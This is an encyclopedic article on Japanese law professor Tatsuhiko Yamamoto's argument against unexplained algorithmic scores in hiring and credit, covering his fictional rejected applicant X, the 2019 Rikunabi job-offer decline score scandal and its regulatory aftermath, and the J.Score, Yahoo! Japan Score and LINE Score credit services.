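# Tatsuhiko Yamamoto on AI Scoring in Hiring and Credit in Japan

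## The rejected applicant: Yamamoto's argument against unexplained scores

Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, born in 1976, is a Japanese scholar of constitutional law. He studied at Keio University in Tokyo and is now a professor at its law school. Since 2017 he has warned that companies which score people by algorithm can shut them out of work and credit without telling them why. He set out this warning in *Osoroshii Big Data* ("Scary Big Data", 2017) and in *AI to Kenpo* ("AI and the Constitution", 2018), a collection he edited and partly wrote. Most of his writing on scoring dates from 2017 to 2019, when Japanese companies began selling scores for hiring and consumer credit. According to a profile from the Science Council of Japan, he has also chaired government panels on the health of online information and on international data governance. His recent work, such as the 2026 talk *Constitutional Law,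 "Faith", and Science*, centres on the attention economy, in which social media companies profit from attracting people's attention.

Profiling means using data about a person to predict traits or behaviour, such as ability, health or creditworthiness. A score is a number or grade that sums up such a prediction. The administrative lawyer Akemi Yokota (2019) reviews *AI to Kenpo* in *効率性や経済合理性を「ほどほどに」統御するための公法学* (roughly, "Public law for keeping efficiency in moderate check") and recounts the five steps into which Yamamoto divides the process. First, a company collects data on many people. Second, software searches the data for correlations that no human would have noticed. Third, the company applies those correlations to one person's data, which is the profiling proper. Fourth, it uses the resulting prediction for some purpose, such as sorting job applications. Fifth, it tracks what happens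 to the person, checks the prediction, and feeds the result into the next round.

The patterns can be used to infer much more than people have disclosed. Saijo (2025), in *ビッグデータやＡＩを正しく恐れよう* ("Let us fear big data and AI correctly"), quotes an example from the 2017 book: women of a certain age who buy unscented lotion, a particular supplement and a large bag at about the same time are probably pregnant. A shop that knows this pattern can infer a pregnancy from the three purchases without being told about it.

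### Applicant X

Yamamoto bases his argument on a story about a fictional student, X. He credits the story to *Osoroshii Big Data* and reused it in papers for government panels, including the slides *憲法調和的なAI社会は可能か？* ("Is an AI society in harmony with the constitution possible?") and the memo *AI 時代のプライバシーとデータ保護* (2019) ("Privacy and data protection in the age of AI").

X is in the fourth year of university and applies to Y, a telecommunications company that uses software to predict how well each applicant would do the job. Y keeps the algorithm secret, so outsiders don't know which facts about an applicant count, or how much. Y rejects X. X then learns that the software draws on far more than the application form, including social media, and wonders whether the reason was an online friendship with a civic activist, or a "like" given some years ago to a photograph of a foreign dissident.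 X wants to work at Y badly enough to graduate without a job, work in a fast-food restaurant for a year and apply again. Y rejects X again, and so do companies B and C, which have installed the same system.

X asks Y to disclose how the system reached its decision. Y refuses, calling this a trade secret. Not knowing what to improve, X moves from one low-paid job to the next, always at employers that do not use such software. X studies business alone in the evenings and at 30 applies online to bank D for a loan to start a company. The bank, which also uses software to predict whether applicants will repay, refuses the loan without giving a reason. X cannot tell whether the years of low-paid work were the cause.

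Every organisation that uses such predictions refuses X for several more years, and X comes to feel socially inferior. X discovers that many other people are in the same position, repeatedly excluded because of low scores and unable to find out how to recover. Yamamoto calls this group a virtual slum. X does not dare to talk to the others, because contact with them on social media is rumoured to lower one's score further. In the last scene, an organisation that monitors users' health sends X a message saying that X seems to be depressed and should take care, and this destroys what will to live X still had.

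This fictional case is not evidence of how often such things happen, but it shows how one refusal can lead to another. B and C repeat Y's verdict because they run Y's software. Bank D runs software for a different purpose, but by then the earlier refusals have given X a work history that a lender may hold against an applicant. Secrecy keeps X from stopping this at any point. Yamamoto notes that a black box, a scoring process whose inputs and weights the scored person cannot learn, may have technical or legal causes. X's problem is at least partly legal. Y may understand its own system well but decline to explain it, in which case better methods for explaining AI would not help X unless someone obliged Y to share the explanation.

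The idea of the virtual slum soon spread to consultants. Irikura (2019), in *人事の原則* ("Principles for human resources"), a feature for the magazine *Works*, interviewed Yamamoto and Yamori, a manager at the consultancy Deloitte Tohmatsu. Yamori pointed out that lenders, landlords and employers had so far judged people by separate criteria and hardly ever shared their assessments. Someone who was refused a loan could still get a job, which might then help them get the loan. A score used in all these fields would end that second chance. Yamori's team estimated that 340 to 540 million people across the G20 countries might fall into virtual slums if the world relied far too much on scoring. The magazine presented this projection as a hypothesis.

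### A probability about a group

Yamamoto's argument for treating unexplained scores as a constitutional matter, rather than bad luck or bad business, begins with how software makes predictions. The software groups people who share attributes into segments and finds how members of each segment tend to behave. It then matches a new person to a segment and bases its prediction on that segment. Yamamoto told Irikura that however fine the segments are, the result is only a statement that people in the group are likely to do something. He calls the statistical picture of a person a "data double" and holds that it never fully matches the person.

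A second reason for the mismatch is that data are never complete. Yamamoto gives the example of colleagues talking in the office toilets. They may say what they really think of their boss only there, and privacy rules out recording those conversations.

To illustrate the first point with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people apply to a company, and 200 of them fall into a segment in which 70% of recruits quit within a year, compared with 20% among the other 800. If the company rejects the whole segment, it turns away 140 people who would have quit and 60 who would have stayed. If it then hires 100 of the others, it can expect 20 to quit, compared with 30 if it had chosen at random from all 1,000. The policy benefits the company even though it is wrong about 30% of the people it rejects.

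Finer segments reduce these errors. Suppose more data let the company split the 200 into two halves, one with a quitting rate of 90% and the other with 50%, and it rejects only the first half. It now wrongly rejects 10 people who would have stayed, instead of 60, though it also hires 50 who will quit. Wrongful rejections disappear only if the quitting rate in the rejected segment is 100%. Tracking outcomes helps the company identify bad hires but hardly ever bad rejections, because rejected applicants never join and its records never show which of them would have stayed.

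Yamamoto sets this against respect for the individual, the principle of Article 13 of Japan's constitution. He finds four sides to it:

- human dignity, meaning first of all the safety of life and body;
- freedom from the hold of the group, so that nobody settles in advance what a person can do or be from a fixed attribute such as birth;
- autonomy, the ability to design one's own life and follow the design;
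- respect for the diversity of what people then choose.

Yokota reports that Yamamoto treats freedom from the group and autonomy as the core, with dignity as their precondition and diversity as their outcome. Yamamoto thinks scoring endangers the two core values. Freedom from the group is a lesson from the status system of premodern Japan, under which a farmer's child had to farm and could not freely choose a spouse. He argues that sorting people into segments puts them back into groups, and that a person whom a company judges by segment loses some control over their future. In his 2019 memo, he asks whether the score might become a new "status".

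A segment is like a caste only up to a point. A farmer's son could do nothing about being one, whereas many of the attributes in a modern profile are things the person did. All selection among strangers also generalises; an employer who prefers applicants with good grades is relying on a generalisation about a group too. Yamamoto can say, as his slides hint, that treating people as individuals has always taken time and money, and that automatic scoring makes it very quick and cheap not to. He adds that people tend to trust a computer's output too much, and that relying on it is efficient even with some error. The constitutional question is how much error about individuals a society should accept for the sake of efficiency. This argument seems to me too modest to show that scoring violates Article 13, but it does show why the company cannot answer the 60's complaint by pointing to its savings.

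 That is a smaller claim than a breach of Article 13, and easier to defend.

### The freedom to start again

Yamamoto distrusts what he calls the "More Data" principle, the idea that more data will fix bad predictions, because a system that keeps all past data and uses every available kind of information conflicts with two further limits. People must be able to leave their past behind, and nobody should suffer for what they could never change. He takes each limit from a Supreme Court decision.

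The first comes from the Supreme Court of Japan's "Reversal" judgment of 8 February 1994 (*1989 (O) 1649*). In 1964 four men got into a fight with two US Marines in Okinawa, then under American rule, and one of the Marines died. A court sentenced one of the four to three years in prison for injury. After his parole he moved to Tokyo, drove a bus and married, and told neither his employer nor his wife about the conviction. In 1977 a former juror published a prize-winning book about the trial, *Gyakuten* ("Reversal"), which used the man's real name but pseudonyms for all the jurors. The man sued for three million yen. The lower courts awarded him 500,000 yen, and the Supreme Court upheld the award. It held that a person who has served a sentence has an interest in keeping the conviction undisclosed, to protect their new life and rehabilitation. Yamamoto draws from this a "freedom to start life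 over", which he marks with a question mark, and a need to free people from data stigma.

Part of this applies fairly well to private scoring. The defendant was a private author, and the court said explicitly that its reasoning applies to private individuals and organisations as much as to public agencies. It reached that conclusion through the tort provisions of the Civil Code. But the wrong in the case was publication, whereas Y forms an opinion of X and keeps it to itself. Under the judgment, a court must also weigh the person's interest against the reasons for disclosure, and an employer choosing staff would have its own reasons for the court to weigh. The analogy works best where one company passes a damaging score to another, since the second company then learns something about the person that it would not otherwise have known.

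The second decision is the Supreme Court of Japan's *2012 (Ku) 984*, of 4 September 2013. The Civil Code gave a child born outside marriage half the inheritance share of a child born within it. The court held that this rule had violated the guarantee of equality in Article 14 of the Constitution by July 2001 at the latest. The court wrote that it was no longer permissible to disadvantage children for something they "had no choice or chance to correct". Yamamoto extends this reasoning to inborn traits such as genetic information. Using these traits may well improve a prediction, and an actuary might call their use fair for that reason. Yokota explains that Yamamoto sees a conflict here between the actuarial and constitutional ideas of fairness.

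This decision is harder to apply to other cases. It concerned a statute, and the sentence about choice came at the end of a long survey of changing families, foreign laws and treaties, none of which the court treated as decisive on its own. Private employers are also in a different legal position. Quimbee's *Mitsubishi Resin, Inc. v. Takano* describes a case the court decided in 1973, in which a company had dismissed a graduate after a trial period for concealing his student activism. His situation is uncomfortably close to that of X, who worries about an activist friend. In a later ruling, the Supreme Court of Japan cited the 1973 judgment for the rule that constitutional liberties govern relations between the state and individuals, and do not apply directly or by analogy between private parties.

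X's case also fits the inheritance decision poorly. X chose the friendship and clicked the "like", and lacks the "chance to correct" only because Y will not say what needs correcting. One could stretch the court's phrase to cover that, but the court was talking about birth. Neither decision gives anyone a right to an explanation.

So X could not expect to win against Y in court by relying on these two rulings. But Yamamoto's argument does not quite depend on X winning. In the preface to *AI to Kenpo*, as Yokota summarises it, he argues that a constitution obliges the state to act so that constitutional principles hold in the market, and rejects the common view that it only restrains the state. On this reading, legislators can use the rulings as guidance on which values a law on scoring ought to protect.

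### Are human recruiters any better?

Human recruiters are also biased, and they don't explain their decisions either. Fumiaki Kobayashi, a member of parliament who had once handled recruitment at the telecommunications company NTT Docomo, raised the point about bias with Yamamoto in a 2019 Keio University roundtable, *How to Create a Free and Fair Society Amidst AI Networking*. Kobayashi said people think hiring becomes something special when AI is involved, but everyone has biases from their upbringing, which is why companies use several interviewers. He said using several AIs with different biases would amount to the same thing.

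Yamamoto conceded that companies had never explained rejections, but said they hardly needed to when a human recruiter relied on an application form and an interview. He told Irikura that applicants could make a fair guess at what had gone wrong, such as a badly written passage on the form or the wrong attitude in the interview, and do better next time. AI uses many more inputs, he argued, so applicants can no longer guess why they were rejected. He mentioned one company's recruitment app that records how applicants move their fingers while they answer questions.

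The reply is partly right. X does have far more to worry about than an applicant who faced a single interviewer, and nobody can prepare for a test of finger movements they do not know about. But an applicant who has to guess why an interviewer rejected her may guess wrong. A woman rejected for being a woman may conclude that she spoke too quietly, and spend a year fixing something that was never the problem. Even if she guesses correctly, she still cannot improve. The reply also depends on the number of hidden inputs, which has no necessary connection with AI. If software looked only at exam results, its reasons for rejecting someone would be easier to guess than most interviewers' reasons.

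Companies B and C in the scenario point to a better answer. In the invented numbers, 700 of the 1,000 applicants would have stayed, and the system wrongly rejected 60 of them. If three companies use that system, all three reject the same 60 people. If three human recruiters each wrongly rejected 60 of the 700, but independently of each other, the chance that all three would reject a given suitable applicant would be (60/700)³, or about 0.06%. On average, that is less than one person among the 700. The recruiters are no more accurate than the software, but their mistakes fall on different people, so a suitable applicant who keeps trying will almost always get in somewhere.

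Real recruiters are not independent. When most of them share a prejudice against women or certain universities, they produce something like a virtual slum without any computer. Still, the calculation shows that Kobayashi's defence requires several AIs with different biases rather than one system that every employer buys. Another participant in the Keio University roundtable, Mitsuo Wakameda of the electronics company NEC, worried that a common algorithm would fill every company with the same type of person.

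Some people would still prefer to have a machine decide. When Yokota discussed *AI to Kenpo* with a study group of legal and political scholars, members asked whether impersonal processing might be better than an official's whim, at least where a statute fixes the criteria. She answered that some circumstances are hard to quantify, and that a system overlooks people on whom it has little data. When Yamamoto asked his own seminar students whether they would rather have an AI or a human decide on their job applications, they split exactly in half.

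Yamamoto himself sees benefits in the technology. In a passage of the 2017 book that Saijo quotes, he wrote "Big data is frightening" and then immediately called it wonderful. He told Irikura that a recruiter with thousands of application forms gets tired and stops reading properly, and that different recruiters apply different standards. In his view, software can help with both problems, and it can show people strengths they had not noticed in themselves. At the roundtable he suggested that it might help disabled applicants in particular, because a human interviewer may see the disability first and stereotype the applicant, while a system with many inputs can treat the disability as one fact among others.

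Yamamoto told Irikura that he was not saying the use of AI should be restricted, but his memo of the same year includes regulation by industry, again with a question mark, among the possible responses to scoring. He wants to restrict scoring that leaves people like X with no way to find out what happened or to contest it.

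## The Rikunabi case: job-offer decline scores sold to employers

Rikunabi is one of Japan's largest job sites for students about to graduate. On 1 August 2019, two years after Yamamoto published the story of X, the newspaper *Nihon Keizai Shimbun* reported that the site's operator, Recruit Career, was selling employers predictions of which applicants would turn down their job offers. Recruit Career sold this prediction, called *naitei jitai ritsu* (job-offer decline rate), through a service named Rikunabi DMP Follow.

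Employers wanted the score because Japanese companies hire graduates all at once, which makes a declined offer hard to replace. Kudo, Arai and Ema (2020), in *Ethical Issues Regarding the Use of AI Profiling Services for Recruiting*, explain that students in the same year group look for jobs at the same time and register on the Rikunabi site for their year of graduation. The site for 2020 graduates had 31,564 companies and about 800,000 students. A student may collect several offers and decline all but one, and by then most other candidates have offers too. The market in 2019 also favoured students. In a survey by MEXT, the education ministry, 92.9% of companies that had recruited that year called it a seller's market.

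Making extra offers only partly protects employers against declined offers. Eiko Tokunaga (2012) of the Recruit Works Institute found in *大卒新卒採用の展望* ("The outlook for graduate hiring") that companies with declined offers had generally made more offers than planned and still missed their hiring plans. If too many students accept, a company can't simply withdraw the surplus offers, because Japanese courts hold that a formal offer creates an employment contract, as the labour lawyer Ryo Sasaki (2020) explains in *大学新卒採用における労働問題* ("Labour problems in graduate hiring").

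Suppose a company needs 100 recruits and expects half the students to decline, so it makes 200 offers. If only 40% decline, it has 120 recruits to pay. If 60% decline, it has 80, and few students left to approach. Employers still have this problem. According to NLI Research Institute (2024), about 63.6% of students had declined at least one offer by graduation, up from under 50% in 2014.

### From browsing history to stars

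Recruit Career launched the service in March 2018 as a trial product. It described the method in *Administrative Admonishment and Administrative Directive regarding "Rikunabi DMP Follow"* (2019). For each client, it took the previous year's applicants who had withdrawn or declined an offer and examined how they had browsed and used Rikunabi. Kudo and colleagues add that the company compared these applicants with students who had accepted. It built a forecasting model from the differences and ran it on each current applicant's activity log.

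A student who used the site in much the same way as students who had declined offers the year before would therefore get a high score. This applies the segment method that Yamamoto criticises to loyalty instead of ability. Recruit Career did not publish the algorithms, so students could not find out whether, for example, reading a rival company's page late in the season affected their scores.

Recruit Career also had to work out which Rikunabi user was which applicant. Until February 2019 it relied on cookies, small pieces of text that let a website recognise a browser. Sugiyama, who co-wrote an analysis of the case for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reconstructs the procedure:

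1. Recruit Career gave a sister company, Recruit Communications, the browsing histories of Rikunabi users, labelled with cookie numbers instead of names.
2. The client asked its applicants to fill in a web survey. Through the survey, Recruit Communications collected the client's own number for each applicant, together with the client's cookie in that person's browser.
3. Recruit Communications linked the two sets of cookies, calculated the scores and returned them under the applicant numbers.
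4. The client looked up the names.

The detour had a legal advantage under Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI). The Act requires consent before a company passes someone's personal data to another company, but it did not treat a cookie number as personal data if the company sending it could not readily tell whose it was, even when the recipient could. A 2020 amendment narrowed this gap.

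In March 2019 Recruit Career replaced its indirect method of identifying applicants with a direct one, in which clients sent it applicants' names and it matched them with Rikunabi accounts. Toshiyuki Takeda of Kwansei Gakuin University, in *リクナビ事案の概要と教育分野への示唆* ("Overview of the Rikunabi incident and implications for education"), regards this version as the greater problem for data protection. The effect on students was much the same, since under both versions the employer could see each named applicant's score.

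The scores ran from 0.0 to 1.0, and clients could receive them as stars or other symbols. In a sample report, a student with a score of 0.1 has one star, a student with 0.4 has two and a student with 0.61 has three. Recruit Career pointed out that a score of 0.4 did not mean a 40% chance of declining, so the word "rate" is slightly misleading. Takeda gives the price as 4 to 5 million yen a year. According to Japan Press Weekly, 34 clients paid a total of at least 130 million yen, which is about 3.8 million yen per client or 1,700 yen per student scored.

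It is uncertain whether the scoring used artificial intelligence. Sugiyama writes that Recruit Communications trained a machine learning model, whereas Kudo and colleagues think the method was probably less sophisticated. They still call the case the first in Japan in which AI in hiring became a social problem, because some newspapers and broadcasters described the service as AI. The distinction would not have helped the students much, since a simple formula is as opaque to them as a neural network if nobody discloses it.

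### Who was scored, and who had agreed

The published figures differ because they count different things. These are Recruit Career's own, from 26 August 2019:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 38 companies | clients with a contract for the service |
| 34 companies | clients that had received scores |
| 74,878 students | everyone scored: 12,330 members of the 2019 site and 62,548 of the 2020 site |
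| 7,983 students | members of the 2020 site whose data went to clients without the necessary consent |

Sugiyama counts 35 buyers, without explaining the difference.

Once it matched students by name, Recruit Career needed their consent, so it rewrote its privacy policy in March 2019. Students agreed to the policy on several screens, such as those for registering or booking an information session, but staff failed to update some of them. The 7,983 students had applied to companies using the scores but had never agreed to the new text, because they had not used functions such as bookings or web tests since the change. The figure does not measure how many students were unaware of the score.

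The remaining members of the 2020 site counted as having consented. Yet in the new text, Recruit Career said only that it might use their registered details and activity history for purposes such as "providing information that supports recruiting activities" to companies. It did not mention a score predicting whether they would decline an offer. The figure also leaves out the cookie method, for which Recruit Career had not sought consent.

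### The regulators' response

The Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), which enforces the APPI, questioned Recruit Career on 9 July 2019. The company decided on 31 July to suspend the service. After the newspaper report the next evening, it announced that the suspension would last until it had considered a more detailed explanation, so a restart remained possible. On 2 August the Tokyo Labour Bureau, a local branch of the labour ministry, began its own investigation, and Recruit Career discovered the faulty screens the same day. It ended the service on 4 August. Kudo and colleagues infer that the investigation, criticism from the education minister and anger on social media had changed the company's view of the affair.

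On 26 August the PPC issued a recommendation, which tells a company to correct a violation but imposes no fine. It was the commission's first recommendation, according to MLex's *Recruit Career receives Japan privacy commission's first corrective recommendation for data misuse* (2019). The PPC found that Recruit Career had broken the APPI in three ways. It had designed the service without considering how the law applied to exchanging data with clients, it had no organisation that could catch the consent error, and it had passed on 7,983 people's data without consent. The PPC also gave the company guidance, a milder measure, to explain such transfers clearly enough for people to decide whether to agree. Kudo and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the PPC was criticising the text that students saw or the one they should have seen.

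None of these findings concerns whether the scores were accurate or whether an employer should have them at all. On the August findings alone, Recruit Career could have kept selling scores if it had written a clear policy and obtained everyone's consent.

The Tokyo Labour Bureau addressed the substance of the case more directly. On 6 September it decided that the service had violated the Employment Security Act and the guidelines under it, according to Recruit Holdings' *Administrative Directive from the Tokyo Labor Bureau to Recruit Career Co., Ltd* (2019). The bureau instructed Recruit Career to check all its job-advertising and placement businesses for violations, answer the scored students' inquiries properly, and run its business in line with the main purpose of recruiting and placement. Kudo and colleagues connect this last instruction with the Act's idea of an intermediary as someone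 who helps both sides reach an employment contract. On their reading, Recruit Career should have looked after the students' interests as well as its clients'.

They also consider whether the score might be "secret" information, which the guidelines forbid an intermediary to disclose without good reason. A student hesitating over an offer is unlikely to say so, and has an interest in the employer not finding out. But a score is arguably only an evaluation based on personal information, and the bureau did not settle the question.

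The labour ministry also wrote to the job-advertising industry that September, asking for proper conduct. A Recruit Career executive spoke about the bureau's guidance and the company's improvements at a meeting in February 2020, according to the Association of Job Information of Japan (2020) in *『求人メディア適正化セミナー』開催報告* ("Report on the seminar on proper job advertising").

According to Recruit Holdings' *Administrative Admonishment and Administrative Directive from the Personal Information Protection Commission* (2019), the PPC acted again on 4 December, issuing a recommendation to both Recruit Career and its parent, Recruit, on the aspects of the service it had not dealt with in August. Recruit had also bought the service for its own hiring, and the PPC gave it separate guidance as a client because it had not properly told applicants how it would use their data. Sugiyama quotes the commission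 as calling the cookie method "very inappropriate services, which circumvented the spirit of the law". Recruit Holdings, the group's listed holding company, expected no significant effect on its results for the year.

### What the clients did with the scores

Recruit Career apologised for a "lack of understanding students' point of view" and for weak governance. Because the service was a trial product, it had bypassed the usual checks. One department had drafted the new privacy policy, another had put it on the site, and nobody was responsible for the whole. The company defended itself against the most serious suspicion, that the scores were used for selection, by saying that clients had to agree not to use them that way and that its sales representatives had checked actual use before and after delivery.

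The clients gave similar accounts. Honda was the first to be publicly named, followed by Toyota, Mitsubishi Electric and others. In the explanations that Kudo and colleagues collected, thirteen companies, including the insurer Aflac and the zip manufacturer YKK, mentioned following up with applicants. Mitsubishi Electric had analysed the behaviour of people who declined, and the Daiwa Institute of Research group had been testing technology for future use in recruitment. Takeda supposes that clients could also have used the scores to predict how many recruits would join and adjust their hiring plans.

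The scores were an odd tool for that last purpose. A company that wants to know how many of its 200 offers will be declined needs one number for the whole group and no names. Recruit Career delivered a score for each person. These scores directly gave clients a way to distinguish between applicants, but they were not percentages, so a client could not add them up to get the expected number of declines without first checking them against its own past results.

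The scores also covered applicants who might withdraw during selection, before the company had decided whether to hire them. A recruiter who has seen three stars beside a name cannot easily forget them when choosing between two equally good candidates. Kudo and colleagues quote press reports in which one personnel officer said that, if students' evaluations were equal, it was efficient to concentrate on those with a 5% chance of declining over those with a 50% chance. They do not identify the officer as a client, but the remark shows how tempting it would be to use the scores this way.

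Even an employer that kept its promise could have used the score to pick out wavering students and pressure them. "Following up" may mean a friendly lunch with future colleagues, but it may also mean pressure. Sasaki describes a practice called *owahara*, short for harassment to make students end their job search. Some companies have told students in the interview room to phone other employers and withdraw, and others have shouted at students who tried to decline. In a 2019 government survey, 13.4% of final-year students said they had experienced *owahara*, down from 19.9% in 2015. Sasaki is writing about employers in general and doesn't discuss Rikunabi.

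The PPC and Labour Bureau findings that Recruit published do not identify anyone whom a company rejected because of a score, and Sugiyama says only that the system "may have cost them a job offer". Students would have found such a rejection hard to prove. From 21 August they could check on a special website whether Recruit Career had used their data for the service, but they would also have needed to know how the employer reached its decision.

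### Yamamoto's remarks on the case

A week after the newspaper report, Yamamoto spoke about profiling to the Consumer Commission, an advisory body in Japan's Cabinet Office. The commission's minutes, 消費者委員会 (2019), show that he briefly brought up the Rikunabi case. His handout, *プロファイリングと消費者保護* (2019) ("Profiling and consumer protection"), does not mention it.

Yamamoto first used the decline rate as an example in an argument about privacy. In 1964 the Tokyo District Court ruled on *After the Banquet*, a novel by Yukio Mishima about the married life of a recognisable politician. The court held that even fiction can invade privacy if readers could reasonably take it for fact. Yamamoto said a decline rate is only a probabilistic prediction, so the question is whether ordinary people treat it as a guess or as likely to be true. He concluded that profiling may invade privacy if people believe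 such predictions, but his example there was predicting depression, and he did not say that Recruit Career had broken the law.

Yamamoto later named "the Rikunabi problem" as an example of a black box that keeps people from knowing what to improve. A commission member asked whether job seekers could find out if a company used scoring. Yamamoto replied that companies had to announce their purposes for using personal data, but that no law required them to disclose that they used AI in hiring.

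He returned to the case that October in the monthly magazine of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. His article, *信用スコアの課題と今後* (2019) ("Credit scores: problems and prospects"), is mostly about consumer credit. Near the end, he wrote that the Rikunabi problem had hinted at the danger that the score, a false digital image, could take on a life of its own and unjustly deprive people of opportunities. He did not claim that any student had lost a job.

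Yamamoto's interview in *Works* appeared the same autumn and does not mention the case, although the magazine's publisher, the Recruit Works Institute, belongs to Recruit Holdings. Kudo and colleagues note that the issue also contained draft principles for AI in personnel work, including respect for individual rights and accountability for a system's output.

In one respect the students were worse off than X, who knew that the company used software and could ask for an explanation, whereas they did not know there was anything to ask about. But the case offers little support for the idea of a virtual slum. X got the same result everywhere because several employers used one system, while Recruit Career fitted its model to each client, so a student likely to decline one company's offer might accept another's. Students who decline offers also have other offers, so those a client avoided would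 often have had other choices.

An anxious student with no offers might be an exception, if the model treated browsing dozens of companies as a sign of having many options. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened without access to the algorithms.

Kudo and colleagues trace the scandal to the relationship between students, the platform that analysed their data and the employers that bought the results. Earlier research on profiling in hiring had concentrated on biased data and on discrimination by race or gender. They argue that the platform designed its service without considering how it would benefit the students, who supplied the data and were in the weakest position. Students are still in a weak position in a seller's market, when employers compete for them, although it is less obvious. Sasaki points out that the employer still chooses whom to hire and has far more information and experience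 than a student looking for a first job.

Takeda suggests that students may have had little choice but to accept the site's terms, which would make their consent doubtful even where Recruit Career had obtained it. Kudo and colleagues cite a newspaper survey, conducted after the scandal, in which about 40% of current and future job seekers said they would use Rikunabi less. Some universities announced that they would stop inviting Recruit Career's staff to lecture or stop introducing students to its services.

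## Consumer credit scores: J.Score, Yahoo! Japan Score and LINE Score

Recruit Career scored students without their knowledge, while other companies openly invited people to get a score. The Japan Times reported in 2019 that businesses were devising their own credit scores because Japan had no counterpart to FICO, the standard American one. J.Score, Yahoo! Japan Score and LINE Score each covered more than a million people, but only LINE Score is still in use.

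### J.Score

Mizuho Bank and the telecommunications company SoftBank each owned half of J.Score, which began lending on 25 September 2017. According to Mizuho Bank's *みずほ銀行とソフトバンクの合弁会社J.Scoreが日本初のFinTechサービス「AIスコア・レンディング」を本日より提供開始* (2017) ("J.Score launches AI score lending today"), applicants answered 18 questions in a chat window, saw a score within minutes, and could then try to raise it by adding more than 100 other kinds of information, such as their tastes, lifestyle and dealings with the two parent companies. According to finews.asia's *AI Loans Begin in Japan*, the basic questions covered age and education, and another 140 to 150 optional ones covered personality and hobbies. J.Score used the answers to work out a person's spending habits and attitude to repayment.

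The score then determined the loan terms. Interest ranged from 0.9% to 12% a year, and credit limits from 100,000 to 10 million yen. On a million yen owed for a full year, a borrower would pay 9,000 yen in interest at the lowest rate and 120,000 at the highest. Borrowers who linked their Mizuho and SoftBank accounts got 0.2 percentage points off the rate, or 2,000 yen a year on the same debt.

Ordinary lenders look mainly at current income, so they tend to charge young people more. J.Score wanted to reach these borrowers and tried to predict their future income instead. Students could apply, including foreign students, but every borrower needed a steady income, and nobody could use the money for a business. Yamamoto's fictional X, who wanted to borrow at 30 to start a company, could not have done so through J.Score, however good the score.

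In December 2022 the owners announced that J.Score would transfer its lending business to LINE Credit, end the rewards it arranged for people with scores, and then go into liquidation. Mizuho Bank's *株式会社J.ScoreとLINE Credit株式会社の吸収分割方式による事業統合について* (2022) ("On the business integration of J.Score and LINE Credit") presents this as a pooling of resources, but Free Malaysia Today's *Mizuho, SoftBank to close money-losing AI credit score service* (2022) reports that J.Score had never made a profit and lost 1.5 billion yen in the year to March 2022. About 1.4 million people had scores, but too few used the service to give the model enough data, and data scientists had become expensive. The company had also hoped to sell customers' data with their consent, which was hard to reconcile with a big bank's need for public trust.

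### Yahoo! Japan Score

Yahoo Japan, the country's biggest web portal, scored people without requiring them to apply. In October 2018 it proposed testing the score with partner companies, which might waive deposits or give high scorers early access to bookings. In *ヤフーが保有するビッグデータから開発した「Yahoo!スコア」7月1日よりビジネスソリューションサービスの提供を開始* (2019) ("Business services using Yahoo! Score to start on 1 July"), published on 3 June, it announced a commercial launch for 1 July. The score had four components and a total. The components measured how well Yahoo had verified the user's identity, how trustworthy the user's conduct was, how the user spent money, and how much the user relied on Yahoo's services. The Japan Times lists payment history, shopping reviews and cancelled bookings among the inputs.

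The partners used the scores in quite different ways. TableCheck, a restaurant booking company, sent extra reminders to customers who seemed likely to forget a reservation. A bicycle-sharing service offered special prices to users it expected to behave well. Two freelance marketplaces, Lancers and Crowdworks, used the scores to match workers with clients or to decide who should get job offers first. Yahoo was still arranging the start date for some of these uses. At the time of the announcement, users could not look up their own scores.

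Yahoo scored each of its 48 million ID holders unless they opted out, and argued that they had agreed to this when they registered. It gave a user's score to a partner only if the user accepted a consent screen when linking their Yahoo ID to that partner's service. Many users first heard of the score from the news. One of them, Makoto Niida, told The Japan Times that the lack of clear explanation reminded him of China's surveillance society. Masahiko Shoji, a professor at Musashi University, complained that Yahoo had made the opt-out hard to find.

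Shoji sat on a new privacy board that advised Yahoo and first met on 15 August, two weeks after the Rikunabi story broke. The following month, Yahoo Japan announced in *プライバシーに関する新たな取組みや「Yahoo!スコア」の一部仕様変更のお知らせ* (2019) ("New privacy measures and changes to Yahoo! Score") that it was reversing the default. From 1 October it would create scores only for people who individually agreed, and it would delete existing scores unless the user had already consented to sharing them with a partner. Yahoo cited customers' and experts' opinions and the public mood on privacy. The board's chair, the University of Tokyo law professor George Shishido, welcomed the change and warned against foreign systems that grade the whole person. Yahoo later closed the service.

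Survey research suggests that Yahoo had misjudged what people wanted. Koguchi (2020), in *The potential for credit scores as a service*, used conjoint analysis, which infers how much people value each feature of a service from their choices between imaginary services. Respondents valued opt-in consent and the deletion of scores once a service stopped.

### LINE Score

LINE, Japan's dominant messaging app, announced its score in November 2018. According to TechWave (2018), it would draw on how often people communicated, whether they talked to old friends or new ones, and what news they read and when. Users would also add information about themselves. LINE Score opened on 27 June 2019. The Star's *Line is adding user credit scores and an AI receptionist* (2019) reported that the score would determine interest rates and credit limits for a loan service. That service, LINE Pocket Money, launched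 in August. The score had 5 million users by May 2020, according to LINE Credit's *国内最大規模のスコアリングサービス「LINE Score」、サービス開始1周年を記念し、期間限定で12社の特典を提供* (2020) ("LINE Score marks its first anniversary with offers from 12 companies"). LINE Score had more than 7 million users by the time J.Score closed.

LINE had an advantage over J.Score because it could advertise loans inside an app that people already used every day. LINE Credit (2023) described a lending model that combined LINE Score with conventional credit information, and reported 1.5 million applications and more than 100 billion yen lent since 2019. Washinmura's *LINE Pocket Money Exceeds 300 Billion JPY in Cumulative Loan Disbursements* (2026), a summary of a company announcement, gives totals of 3 million applications and 300 billion yen lent as of March 2026, with the score still in use.

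On 18 August 2026 the Tokyo Metropolitan Government ordered LINE Credit to improve its business because it had failed to check properly whether customers could repay and had lent some of them too much. Japanese lenders must consult a credit bureau and obtain proof of income if a customer's combined borrowing exceeds a million yen. The order tells LINE Credit to develop and monitor its credit-decision systems so that faulty settings do not lead to further violations. It concerns checks that the law requires of every lender, so it is not a ruling on LINE Score. But a lender that relies on faulty systems can also hurt people by approving their loans, a danger missing from the story of X, whom every lender refuses.

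### What Yamamoto grants, and his four problems

Yamamoto's article for the Keidanren magazine appeared in October 2019, the month Yahoo changed its default. He begins with the benefits of scoring, first that lenders able to learn from any record of behaviour can lend to young people and minorities who have no conventional credit history. More varied data can also make assessments more accurate, so that people's credit terms reflect their efforts. Scores can also make it safer for strangers to trade or share things online.

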